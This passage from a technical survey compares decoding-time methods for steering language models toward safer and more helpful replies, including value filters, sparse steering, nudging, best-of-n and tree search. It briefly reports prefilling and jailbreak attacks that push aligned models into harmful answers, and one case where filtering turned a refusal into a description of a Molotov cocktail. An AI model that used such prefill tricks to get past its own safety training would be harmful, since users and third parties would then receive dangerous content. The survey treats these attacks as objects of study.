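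| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Scorer, copied reward | Scorer, aggregate loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

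On general instructions, ARGS and Transfer Q* made Qwen's replies worse than they were without steering, while both trained scorers improved them. However, the trained scorers had an advantage because they were trained with a reward model of 8 billion parameters, whereas ARGS and Transfer Q* used smaller reward models matched to the size of the base model. The grader also belongs to the same Skywork series as the reward model used to train the scorers, so the two may share some errors.

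The last two columns are a fairer test because both scorers had the same teacher and data. The scorer trained with the aggregate loss was ahead by 2.4 to 3.9 points in all four rows. Hu and colleagues found that scorers trained on copied rewards gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few. Training with the aggregate loss produced more varied scores, which dropped where the text was damaged. So the network learned useful differences in these tests, although the loss alone doesn't guarantee them.

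### Credit for single tokens

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that a related problem affects methods such as GenARM, whose token scores must add up to a score for the whole answer. A model trained this way can raise the total by giving high scores to neutral words like "and" or "the", which weakens the signal from the words that matter.

They measure each token's importance directly. One prompt tells the base model to be helpful, accurate and polite, and another tells it to be less helpful and leave out critical information. For each token in a human-ranked answer, they compute

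Δₜ = | ln p_pos(yₜ) − ln p_neg(yₜ) |

where p_pos and p_neg are the token's probabilities under the two prompts. They divide this by the answer's average Δ and squash the result to a number Sₜ between 0 and 1. Tokens below a threshold get a reward of 0. The others get +Sₜ if people preferred the answer and −Sₜ if they rejected it.

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.20 under the helpful prompt and 0.05 under the unhelpful one, while "the" has 0.50 and 0.48. If the average Δ is 0.5 and the squashing function is tanh, the word gets an importance of 0.99 and "the" gets 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would remove "the".

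The formula takes the absolute difference, so the sign of each token's reward still comes from the whole answer. A polite and accurate phrase in a rejected answer therefore gets a large negative reward. The method is better at finding important tokens than at determining whether each one is good.

Shen and colleagues then train a small "doctor" model on these rewards. For every stretch of text within an answer, the loss compares the probability the doctor assigns to that stretch with the change in an estimated score between the stretch's start and end. A 100-token answer contains 5,050 such stretches. During decoding, the doctor's token probabilities reweight those of the base model, as in GenARM.

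On 300 dialogue prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, LLMdoctor won 57.8% of comparisons with DPO and lost 35.8%. Against GenARM, it won 58.5% and lost 34.3%. Counting each tie as half a win, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against DPO. This fell to 56.6% without the threshold for ignoring neutral tokens, and to 53.2% without the loss over stretches of text. With 300 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 4.4-point benefit of ignoring neutral tokens is uncertain.

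In the same experiments, Transfer Q* did far worse than DPO, with 31.3% wins and 4.1% ties. Chakraborty and colleagues reported about twice that rate of wins and ties. The two teams used different models, and rollout results may depend heavily on which aligned model finishes the replies.

### When steering outruns the scorer

A scorer may be trained on the base model's replies, but steering is meant to produce different ones. The KL divergence measures this difference by averaging, over steered replies, the logarithm of how many times likelier steering made each one. Zhou and colleagues measured 6.4 nats when steering Llama 3 by V, so a typical steered answer was about e^6.4, or 600, times as likely as it would have been without steering. Such answers are rare in a sample from the base model, so the scorer has to extrapolate. The tilt makes this worse because it favours text that the scorer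 overrates.

The training target also becomes outdated. A scorer that learned the base model's value of 0.20 for *fool* underestimates the 0.65 that the decoder reached in the example by continuing to steer.

PARGS's results fit this account. With ten candidates per token, raising λ from 2 to 2.5, which gives the scores more weight, cut the average reward of its summaries from 3.88 to 2.65. A loss of coherence could also explain the drop.

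One response is to refine the scorer in rounds. In each round, developers steer the language model with the current scorer, grade the resulting replies with the reward model and retrain the scorer on them. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2026) takes this approach.

What the scorer learns depends on which model finishes the replies. If the steered decoder writes only the opening and the base model completes it, the scorer still learns V, but for prefixes that steering reaches. If the steered decoder writes the whole reply, the scores account for continued steering, but the target changes every round.

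A second round of data collection may bring only a modest gain for the effort. Zhou and colleagues' second round added only about a point of accuracy. Scorers can also tolerate some change in the base model without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues used their CD-Q scorer to choose between blocks of text from a DPO-trained version of the base model, about 2.5 nats from the original. With 8 candidates per choice, the DPO model did about as well as the original model with 32.

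## Intervening only where it is needed

A tilt with a fixed guidance strength changes the probabilities at every step where the candidates' scores differ, even if the reply was going to be fine. Each change can harm qualities the score doesn't measure, such as helpfulness or style. Steering less often should reduce this harm. It should also limit the damage a poor scorer can do, because scores are most reliable on text like the base model's own.

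### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues replace the tilt with a threshold c. Their decoder removes every token whose value is below c and keeps the others in proportion:

q(i) = p(i) / Z if V(i) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. This is a mask, but the values determine which tokens it blocks. In the running example, setting c = 0.5 removes *fool* and *clown*.

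| | p | V | Filter, c = 0.5 | Tilt, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| fool | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| star | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| clown | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a harmless reply | 0.66 | | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | | 0.51 | 0.16 |

At a step where the filter removes tokens, its KL divergence from the model's original distribution is no smaller than that of a tilt with the same average value. A tilt with λ of about 7.2 also reaches an average value of 0.93, with a divergence of 0.49 nats. The filter's advantage comes at steps where every token passes, because it changes nothing there. Suppose two words are equally likely and have values of 0.95 and 0.75. The filter leaves them at 50% each, while a tilt with λ = 2 moves them to 60% and 40%. That adds only 0.02 nats of divergence, but it accumulates over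 the hundreds of such steps in a long reply.

Einbinder and colleagues describe a selective tilt that sets λ separately at each step, just high enough to bring the average value of the next token up to c. If the average is already at least c, λ is 0. In the example the average is 0.66, so with c = 0.5 this tilt changes nothing and leaves *fool* at 0.30. The filter is stricter because every token has to pass.

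If the values are exact, filtering can't make replies less safe on average, because it removes only the tokens with the lowest values, which raises the mean. Every unfinished text it produces also has a probability of at least c of ending safely.

The decoder draws one token from the base model, rather than scoring the whole vocabulary, and keeps it if its value is at least c. Otherwise it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it falls back on the one with the highest value. If the values were exact and the text so far had a value of at least c, some next token would always pass, because the text's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens. In practice, the estimates can be wrong, or the 40 draws can miss the tokens that would pass. At most settings the fallback occurred in under 10% of replies, but on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness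 data, the strictest setting triggered it in about 70%.

### A limit on needless changes

An intervention is needless if the base model would have finished the reply safely anyway. This happens when the value dips below c partway through a reply that recovers. If a prompt gets a safe reply with probability s, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − s) / s

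When every prompt is safe 90% of the time and c = 0.3, that is 0.429 × 0.111, or 4.8%. At c = 0.5 it is 11%. The 4.8% also holds if some prompts are riskier than others and 90% is the average, because riskier prompts contribute fewer of the safe replies.

The proof follows the odds that a reply will end badly, relative to what they were at the start:

S = ( (1 − V) / V ) ÷ ( (1 − s) / s )

S starts at 1. Among replies that end safely, its expected value after the next token always equals its current value, which makes it a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. For example, if S is 1 after "You are such a", it becomes 0.10 after *friend*, 0.22 after *star*, 2.9 after *clown* and 7.8 after *fool*. Those words open 58%, 27%, 6% and 9% of the harmless replies, and the average of S weighted by these shares is 1.

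By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever holding £21. For the value to fall from 0.9 to below 0.3, S has to rise from 1 to more than (0.7/0.3) × 9 = 21. The chance of that in a safe reply is therefore at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

The limit can be loose. In the running example with c = 0.5, the filter disturbs 15% of harmless replies at the next word, while the formula allows up to 52% over the whole reply.

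### Calibrating the threshold

The proof assumes the true values are known, but a real decoder has only estimates. If a scorer gave a low value to every mention of a weapon, for instance, it would interrupt many replies that were about to become refusals. Its estimates would not behave like a fair game, so the limit would no longer apply.

Einbinder and colleagues restore control over how often the filter disturbs safe replies by measuring this rate directly. They have the base model answer held-out prompts, keep the safe replies and record the lowest estimated value each one reaches. The filter would disturb a reply exactly when this minimum is below the threshold c, so they choose the highest c that keeps the share of disturbed replies within a target α.

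With 860 safe replies and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 43rd lowest minimum. A new safe reply from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 43/861, just under 5%. In the paper's tests, the measured rate closely followed α.

This guarantee holds for any scorer because it concerns only needless interventions. Even a scorer that produced random numbers would meet the 5% target, without making the outputs any safer. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, which an attacker's prompts won't. Finally, "safe" means labeled safe by a judge model, whose labels matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples.

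### What the filter gains

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with small open-weight models on three sets of prompts, many of them harmful requests. Their scorer is a three-layer network that reads the base model's hidden state. They used the same scorer for ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which randomly accepts or rejects candidate tokens with probabilities that depend on their scores. For each method, they varied the steering strength and plotted safety against helpfulness and against similarity to the base model's reply.

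At a given level of safety, the filter's replies stayed closest to the base model's. They were about as helpful as the best rival's, and on one of the three prompt sets the filter had no advantage. The HH-RLHF results show the effect of each level of α.

| Target α | Replies left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 100% | 84% | – |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 50% |
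| 0.25 | 64% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 94% | 45% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 43% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 42% |

The strictest limit on needless changes brought no measurable gain in safety. Raising the share of harmless replies from 84% to 94% meant changing 56% of all replies, although only 16% had been harmful. This was more selective than the rival methods, which changed every reply, but intervention was still common. Helpfulness fell as α rose, though part of that fall was intended, because the judge counted refusing to help with a crime as unhelpful.

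Some of the filter's lead in similarity probably comes from random sampling, because two ordinary samples from the same model also differ. The filter keeps the base model's original sample whenever it passes, while Controlled Decoding samples again from reweighted candidates. Even with λ close to 0, Controlled Decoding would change nearly every reply.

The filter can also make a reply less safe. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined, but the filtered reply differed at a single word and then went on to describe the device. A token that passes the filter has a good chance of leading to a safe reply, but the rest of the text is sampled again and sometimes turns out worse.

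### Does a threshold tolerate errors better?

An error in the scores affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the running example, the token nearest to the threshold of 0.5 is *clown* at 0.40, so errors smaller than 0.1 change nothing. A larger error could readmit *clown* with a probability of 0.14. Under a tilt, every error shifts the distribution. Errors of up to 0.1 in each value can put up to 10% of the probability on the wrong tokens at λ = 2, and up to 46% at λ = 10. When many tokens have values close to the threshold, however, errors affect the filter more than the tilt.

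Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the scores. The filter produced more harmless replies than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 settings (three datasets at five noise levels each).

| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
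| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

But the filter already performed better than Controlled Decoding without noise, and on two of the three datasets, noise hurt the filter's performance more. Controlled Decoding also ran at only one strength, λ = 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by no more than 22%. The test shows that the filter beat Controlled Decoding at a weak setting, but not which method is more robust to a bad scorer.

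### Where alignment training changes the model

The filter still has to score at least one candidate at every step. Predicting which steps matter could save more work, and the changes that alignment training makes may help identify them.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the aligned and unaligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They fed both versions harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Starting the unaligned models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" was enough to cut the share of harmful replies from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. When the researchers instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful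 replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to the training process. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, even the unaligned model tends to continue refusing. Training therefore has little to correct at later positions, so its updates mostly affect the opening.

However, the pattern depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large divergence from the base model throughout the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before committing to an answer, and the effect of its safety training peaks around that decision. Steering only the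 first few tokens would therefore suit the models of 2024 better than these.

Many of the differences have little to do with safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that the tokens the base model favours more than the aligned model does are mostly punctuation and formatting. In *EOPSA* (2026), safety-related tokens made up 29% of the positions where a model and its safer teacher diverged, but 48% of the total divergence. A decoder that intervenes wherever an aligned model would write something different will therefore often change only the style.

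### Four ways to choose the moment

Hu and colleagues compared triggers directly. They used the scorer trained with their aggregate loss and switched the tilt on only at chosen steps, leaving the base model's probabilities alone elsewhere. They tried four kinds of trigger:

- Random: steer each token with a fixed probability.
- Position: steer only the first w tokens.
- Entropy: steer when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
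- Attention: steer when the model has just looked far back in the text, which may signal the start of a new idea.

Entropy is measured as

H = −Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i)

The entropy is 1.28 nats for the four words in the running example and 0.20 nats for a choice between two words at 95% and 5%. Across models and tasks, the best threshold was about 1.0 nats, so the decoder would steer the first choice and skip the second.

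They varied how many tokens each trigger selected, using the same two small models and benchmarks as their scorer tests. The entropy trigger gave the highest rewards across nearly the whole range. Choosing tokens at random did poorly, which means the savings depend on picking the right steps. On harmful requests, the position trigger did about as well as entropy when few tokens were steered, but it stopped improving as more were steered. It did worse on general instructions. The attention trigger gave inconsistent results.

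The positions that the entropy threshold selected help explain this. On harmful requests they clustered near the start of the reply, which fits the early-token evidence, while on general instructions they were spread more evenly. Harmful requests also made the models less certain, so the same threshold selected more tokens.

Entropy doesn't reveal when a model is confident in a harmful token. If the model gave *fool* a probability of 0.97 and *friend* 0.03, the entropy would be only 0.13 and the decoder wouldn't intervene. A value filter would remove *fool* however confident the model was. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later. This limitation matters most for jailbreaks, which can make a model confident about starting a harmful answer.

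### Is steering a fifth of the tokens enough?

In nearly all of Hu and colleagues' larger experiments, the reward peaked when the decoder steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens did not raise the reward further and sometimes lowered it. Their explanation is that a model's confident choices are usually good, so a noisy scorer is more likely to spoil them than improve them. Sparse steering also worked with a higher λ, whereas raising λ while steering every token made some replies to general instructions worse.

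Each row of the table compares sparse steering with steering every token on 100 prompts. Higher grades are again better. "Instruct" is the developer's aligned version.

| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | Every token | High-entropy tokens | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 7.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 17.92 |
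| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 4.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 10.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 11.06 |

On harmful requests, steering every token did slightly better than sparse steering for all three models, but the margins were too small to matter. Sparse steering therefore keeps the safety gain without adding to it. It was clearly better only on general instructions with Qwen, where GPT-4o also graded it higher. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPT-4o's grades were 7.17 out of 10 without steering, 7.18 with every token steered and 7.69 with sparse steering.

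On harmful requests and instructions, sparse steering matched or beat the instruct version in three of the four Qwen comparisons, counting a gap of 2.5 points as a loss. With Llama, it fell far short on instructions. Llama's unsteered replies were repetitive and often copied the prompt, and reweighting can't add fluency that the base model lacks.

The range of 20% to 80% is also less precise than it appears. Hu and colleagues tried many thresholds and reported where the reward was highest, which slightly biases the comparison in favor of sparse steering, since the alternative is a single setting at 100%.

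The reduction in computation is easier to establish. At each steered step, a scorer as large as the base model rates ten candidates, so steering every token adds about ten model passes per token, while steering 20% of tokens adds about two. In most tests, steering 20% matched best-of-8, which takes about eight passes per token. Hu and colleagues put the reduction at about fourfold, but it is closer to 2.7-fold if the base model's own pass is counted.

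Adding sparse steering to best-of-n also reduced the number of samples needed for the same quality. This made sampling 5.5 to 18.9 times as fast as with best-of-n alone, but used about twice the memory because the scorer has to be loaded too.

### Nudging: a small model supplies the word

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) use the base model's uncertainty to decide when to take tokens from a small aligned model. They first compared aligned and unaligned versions of the same models, and called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token was not among the base model's top three. The base model gave its own top token a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

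Their decoder usually uses the small model for one word at a time, when the base model's top probability is below 0.3 or 0.4. Because the models exchange whole words, they don't need to share a vocabulary. The small model also determines when the reply ends.

The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Large model + small aligned model | Large base model alone | Small aligned model alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
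| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 70B + 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B + 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B + 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, only about 10% of the words came from the small model. Many of these were openings such as "Great" or list numbers, while the large base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. This fits the finding that much of what alignment training changes is style. It also means part of the gain comes from getting the base model to answer in steps and then stop. Without help, Gemma 2 27B scored 12.4, far below a 2-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

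Nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy tuning on the same tasks. It also ran 19 times as fast, but that comparison used remote calls that repeatedly reprocessed the whole text. With normal caching, Llama 2 70B kept 87% of its ordinary speed under nudging. In the original proxy tuning paper, proxy tuning slowed a model of that size by a factor of only 1.5.

The evidence on safety is more limited. GPT-4o rated nudged replies to a set of risky prompts as much safer than the base models' replies. Fei and colleagues did not test attacks, and they caution that a small model trained to be harmful could steer a large one in the same way.

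### When more intervention goes with worse answers

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tried nudging with newer models in *To Intervene or Not* and got much less consistent results. They combined nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into pairs and tested them on six benchmarks. Some pairs did better than the base model alone, and others did worse. Qwen models guided by a smaller Qwen did worse on every benchmark.

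The pairs in which the guide intervened most tended to score lowest, and performance was generally poor once the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. The negative correlation between intervention and score was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks, which tested grade-school maths, truthfulness and safety. Gan and colleagues suggest a vicious circle in which a wrong word from the guide makes the base model less certain about how to continue, and this uncertainty triggers the guide again.

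This kind of correlation can arise even if intervening does no harm. A weak guide could cause both the frequent interventions and the wrong answers. A hard task could too, by making the base model uncertain and error-prone. Each correlation is also based on only about nine pairs of models.

Gan and colleagues checked whether the frequency of guidance was itself the problem by rejecting all further guidance once it had been applied to more than 15% of the tokens. Accuracy on the maths problems fell for all four pairs they tested.

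| Guide → base model | Nudging | Nudging, capped at 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen → Llama | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 54% | 46% |
| Gemma → Llama | 59% | 55% |
| Llama → Gemma | 67% | 58% |

They conclude that frequent intervention results from bad guidance rather than causing it. The cap is a crude test, though, because it discards good and bad suggestions alike once the running intervention rate exceeds the limit. It hurt even the last pair, whose average rate was below 15%, probably because interventions cluster early in a reply and push the running rate over the limit.

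Fei and colleagues' threshold test is more informative because it changes how often the guide intervenes while keeping the models and questions the same. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 added more words from the small model, but accuracy stayed roughly level. Within that range, the number of interventions seems to matter less than which model makes them.

The 20% mark also doesn't conflict with Hu and colleagues' results. They count every token whose probabilities the scorer adjusted, even though the base model would often have picked the same token, whereas in nudging every counted token comes from another model. Gan and colleagues' 20% figure is most useful as a warning sign. Developers can measure the share of tokens that come from the guide on about 100 prompts, and a high share is a reason to try a different guide.

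### Blending instead of replacing

As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose BlendIn. When the base model is unsure, it averages the two models' predictions and takes the most probable token:

q(i) = w · p_guide(i) + (1 − w) · p(i)

The weight w is the guide's top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's choice is also plausible under the base model.

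Suppose the guide gives *fool* 0.40 and *friend* 0.38. Nudging would write *fool*. BlendIn sets w to 0.53, which puts *friend* at 0.39 and *fool* at 0.35, so it writes *friend*. But if the guide gave *fool* 0.80 and *friend* 0.10, w would rise to 0.70 and BlendIn would clearly favor *fool*. The guide's influence increases with its confidence, even when it is wrong.

The headline relative gain of up to 50% comes from samples of 100 questions, where the safety test score for one pair of models rose from 10% to 15%. On the full test sets, Gan and colleagues compared BlendIn with nudging in nine combinations of models and benchmarks. Six scores did not change, and three rose by one or two points, which is within the margin of error.

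Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. Nudging with the same Qwen and Llama pair scored 3% on the sample of the safety test and 52% on the full set, a difference too large to be due to chance. BlendIn with its default settings scored 29% on the full set of maths problems in one table and 12% in another. Until someone resolves these differences, the evidence that blending improves on nudging is weak.

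## Sampling several continuations and keeping the best

The methods so far change the probability of the next token. A decoder can instead sample several continuations from the unmodified base model and keep the one with the best score. When the continuations are complete answers, developers can score them with an ordinary reward model, because that is the kind of text it was trained on.

### Best-of-n

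Best-of-n draws n complete answers from the base model, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. To see how far this moves the distribution, rank all possible answers by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be an answer's percentile. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, but the best of n samples falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting that density into the KL formula gives

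KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. It is nearly exact for long answers, which rarely repeat or tie. It is looser when a few answers have most of the probability, as in the running example. Here, each word in that example counts as a complete answer and is scored by its value.

| | Unsteered | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
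| fool | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| star | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| clown | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Expected value | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Bound (nats) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 |

Best-of-2 is almost as efficient as the tilt, which reached 0.84 with 0.16 nats. Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-n is nearly optimal in this sense. They also cite earlier experiments in which best-of-n reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence.

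Best-of-n is limited mainly by what the base model can write. It can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. If 1% of the base model's answers are good, 16 samples include a good one only 15% of the time, and 64 samples include one 47% of the time. The user also has to wait until all n answers are complete.

### Choosing block by block

Mudgal and colleagues' block method makes the same kind of choice several times within one answer. The base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens, a prefix scorer rates them, and the decoder keeps the best block and continues from there. The bound now grows with the number of blocks:

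KL ≤ (number of blocks) × ( ln K − (K − 1)/K )

With four blocks of four candidates each, the bound is 2.55 nats, about the same as for best-of-34, but the model generates only as many tokens as for best-of-4. The user can also read the first block while the model generates the second. However, the method depends on a scorer that works on unfinished text.

Mudgal and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They first rewarded longer replies, because length is easy to measure and avoids reward-model errors. With six candidates per block, the method matched best-of-50 on both length and KL divergence. Steering single tokens also worked well on this task, with a better trade-off than DPO.

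Token-level control barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while block-level control did much better. Neither matched best-of-n, as judged by the larger PaLM 2 model. Block-level control also fell short of best-of-n on summaries. Token-level control had worked for length, so the problem was probably the scorer, which picked the preferred answer in only 63% of pairs. An unreliable scorer may do less damage when it chooses between blocks that the base model wrote unaided than when it adjusts every token.

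Shorter blocks generally gave less improvement for the same divergence. Mudgal and colleagues used blocks of at most 32 tokens because longer ones would lose the savings over best-of-n. Their divergence figures for blocks and for best-of-n are upper bounds, so the comparison may understate how well both methods perform relative to trained models.

### Rejecting segments until one is good enough

A block of fixed length can end in the middle of a phrase, where a reward model's score means little. CARDS, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, cuts the text where the base model becomes uncertain. Models tend to be confident within a phrase and less so at the start of the next one. The decoder works as follows:

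1. The base model writes until the entropy of its next-token distribution passes a threshold, or until the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens.
2. An ordinary reward model scores the whole text so far.
3. The decoder keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β), or always if the score r is at least the target τ. Otherwise it discards the segment and the model tries again.
4. The target τ rises as the answer gets longer.

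With β = 0.5, CARDS has a 14% chance of accepting a segment that scores 1 below the target. It stops at the first candidate it accepts, whereas best-of-n always generates all n.

Rejection sampling can produce the exact tilt over whole answers if τ is the highest reward any answer could earn. It would then reject almost every sample, so Li and colleagues use a lower target and accept an approximation. They measured the saving with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

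| Method | Base-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CARDS took 48 minutes and best-of-20 took 237. GPT-4 also rated answers produced with CARDS higher, giving LLaMA's answers 6.28 with CARDS, 5.80 with best-of-20 and 5.26 without steering. CARDS improved safety much less. On a set of harmful requests, attacks against LLaMA succeeded 93% of the time with CARDS and 100% without it. For Mistral, the rates were 63% with CARDS and 71% without it.

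CARDS raises its target on a fixed schedule. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to set the target from the current state of the text. The target is meant to be a level that the next candidate's estimated soft value will rarely exceed, so the decoder doesn't keep sampling for an outstanding candidate when one is unlikely. The paper proves a limit on how far the output can differ from that of exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates. Errors in those estimates add to this difference. On LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion, the method matched best-of-n with 20–40% fewer model calls on a fixed prompt.

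### Growing a tree of answers

CARDS works only if the score of a partial answer predicts the score of the whole. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation when they cut answers at uncertain tokens. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, dispute this for answers longer than 128 tokens. They found that the score of the first third had little correlation with the final score, even if the text ended at a natural break. The two findings are compatible if reward models score short answers reliably but not the openings of long ones.

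TreeBoN therefore scores unfinished text by adding up the log-ratios between a DPO-trained model and the same model before that training. The sum estimates the change in soft value since the start of the answer. TreeBoN weights the k-th token roughly in proportion to 1/k, so later tokens count for less. The weighted sum no longer corresponds exactly to the change in soft value, but it won more comparisons than the other variants Qiu and colleagues tried.

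In the standard set-up, the base model first writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. The decoder keeps the best 32, and the model continues each of them in four ways, giving 128 longer texts. After two more rounds of pruning and branching, a reward model picks the best of 128 finished answers. This generates as many tokens as best-of-128, but most of them continue promising openings.

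With GPT-4 as the judge, TreeBoN won about 60–65% of comparisons against best-of-128 across several datasets. With 8 openings instead of 128, it used 6.3% of the computation and still won 55%. Each experiment covered 100 prompts, repeated three times, so 55% is barely distinguishable from a tie, though even a tie would mean a large saving in computation.

Part of TreeBoN's advantage may come from the DPO model rather than the tree. That model has already learned the preferences and could generate answers itself, so best-of-n on its answers would be a stronger baseline. In Li and colleagues' timing test, TreeBoN took 96 minutes, somewhat longer than CARDS.

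### Letting a smaller model write the drafts

Another saving comes from having a cheap model write the candidates. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this for mathematical reasoning, one step of the solution at a time. A small draft model writes n versions of the next step. The base model then computes how likely it would have been to write each one, which takes a single pass per step instead of one pass per token. The score of a step y is

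r̃(y) = r(y) + (1/λ) · ln( p_base(y) / p_draft(y) )

The second term corrects for sampling the text from the draft model instead of the base model. The experiments use λ = 20. At that value, a step that is five times as likely under the draft model as under the base model loses 0.08 points on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The decoder then uses soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λr̃) instead of always taking the top one. If the chosen step's score is below 0.5, the decoder discards the drafts, the base model writes n steps itself, and soft best-of-n chooses among those.

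Without this fallback, the output provably comes within ε nats of the ideal tilt of the base model if

n ≥ ( (1 + χ²) · exp(2λR) − 1 ) / ( exp(ε) − 1 )

where R is the highest possible reward and χ² measures the mismatch between the two models. The draft model must also give some probability to every step the base model might write. For λ = 20, R = 1 and ε = 1, the formula requires n to be at least 1.4 × 10¹⁷, even if the two models are identical. The experiments used at most 256 drafts, so the theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit but says nothing useful about these runs.

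The time savings were moderate. Geuter and colleagues steered Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using drafts from models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion. With 4 or 16 drafts, the decoder accepted 77–92% of the drafted steps and cut the time per answer by 17–28% compared with soft best-of-n on the base model alone. For the 14-billion-parameter model with 16 drafts, accuracy fell by a relative 3%. The method sometimes rejected a correct step because the base model would have worded it differently. The tests covered maths and science questions, so the method's effect on safety is unknown.

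### Copying the promising texts

Sequential Monte Carlo develops K texts in parallel. At each step, it adds a token to each text, assigns each text a weight, and draws K texts in proportion to those weights, so promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear. Lipkin and colleagues' method for formal rules, described earlier, works this way.

In Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, the weights come from a learned "twist" function ψ. It estimates

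ψ(s) ≈ E[ φ(x, y) ]

where φ is any positive score for finished text and the base model continues from s. If φ = exp(λr), the ideal ψ is the exponential of λ times the soft value. When the base model proposes the tokens, a text's weight is its new ψ divided by its previous one.

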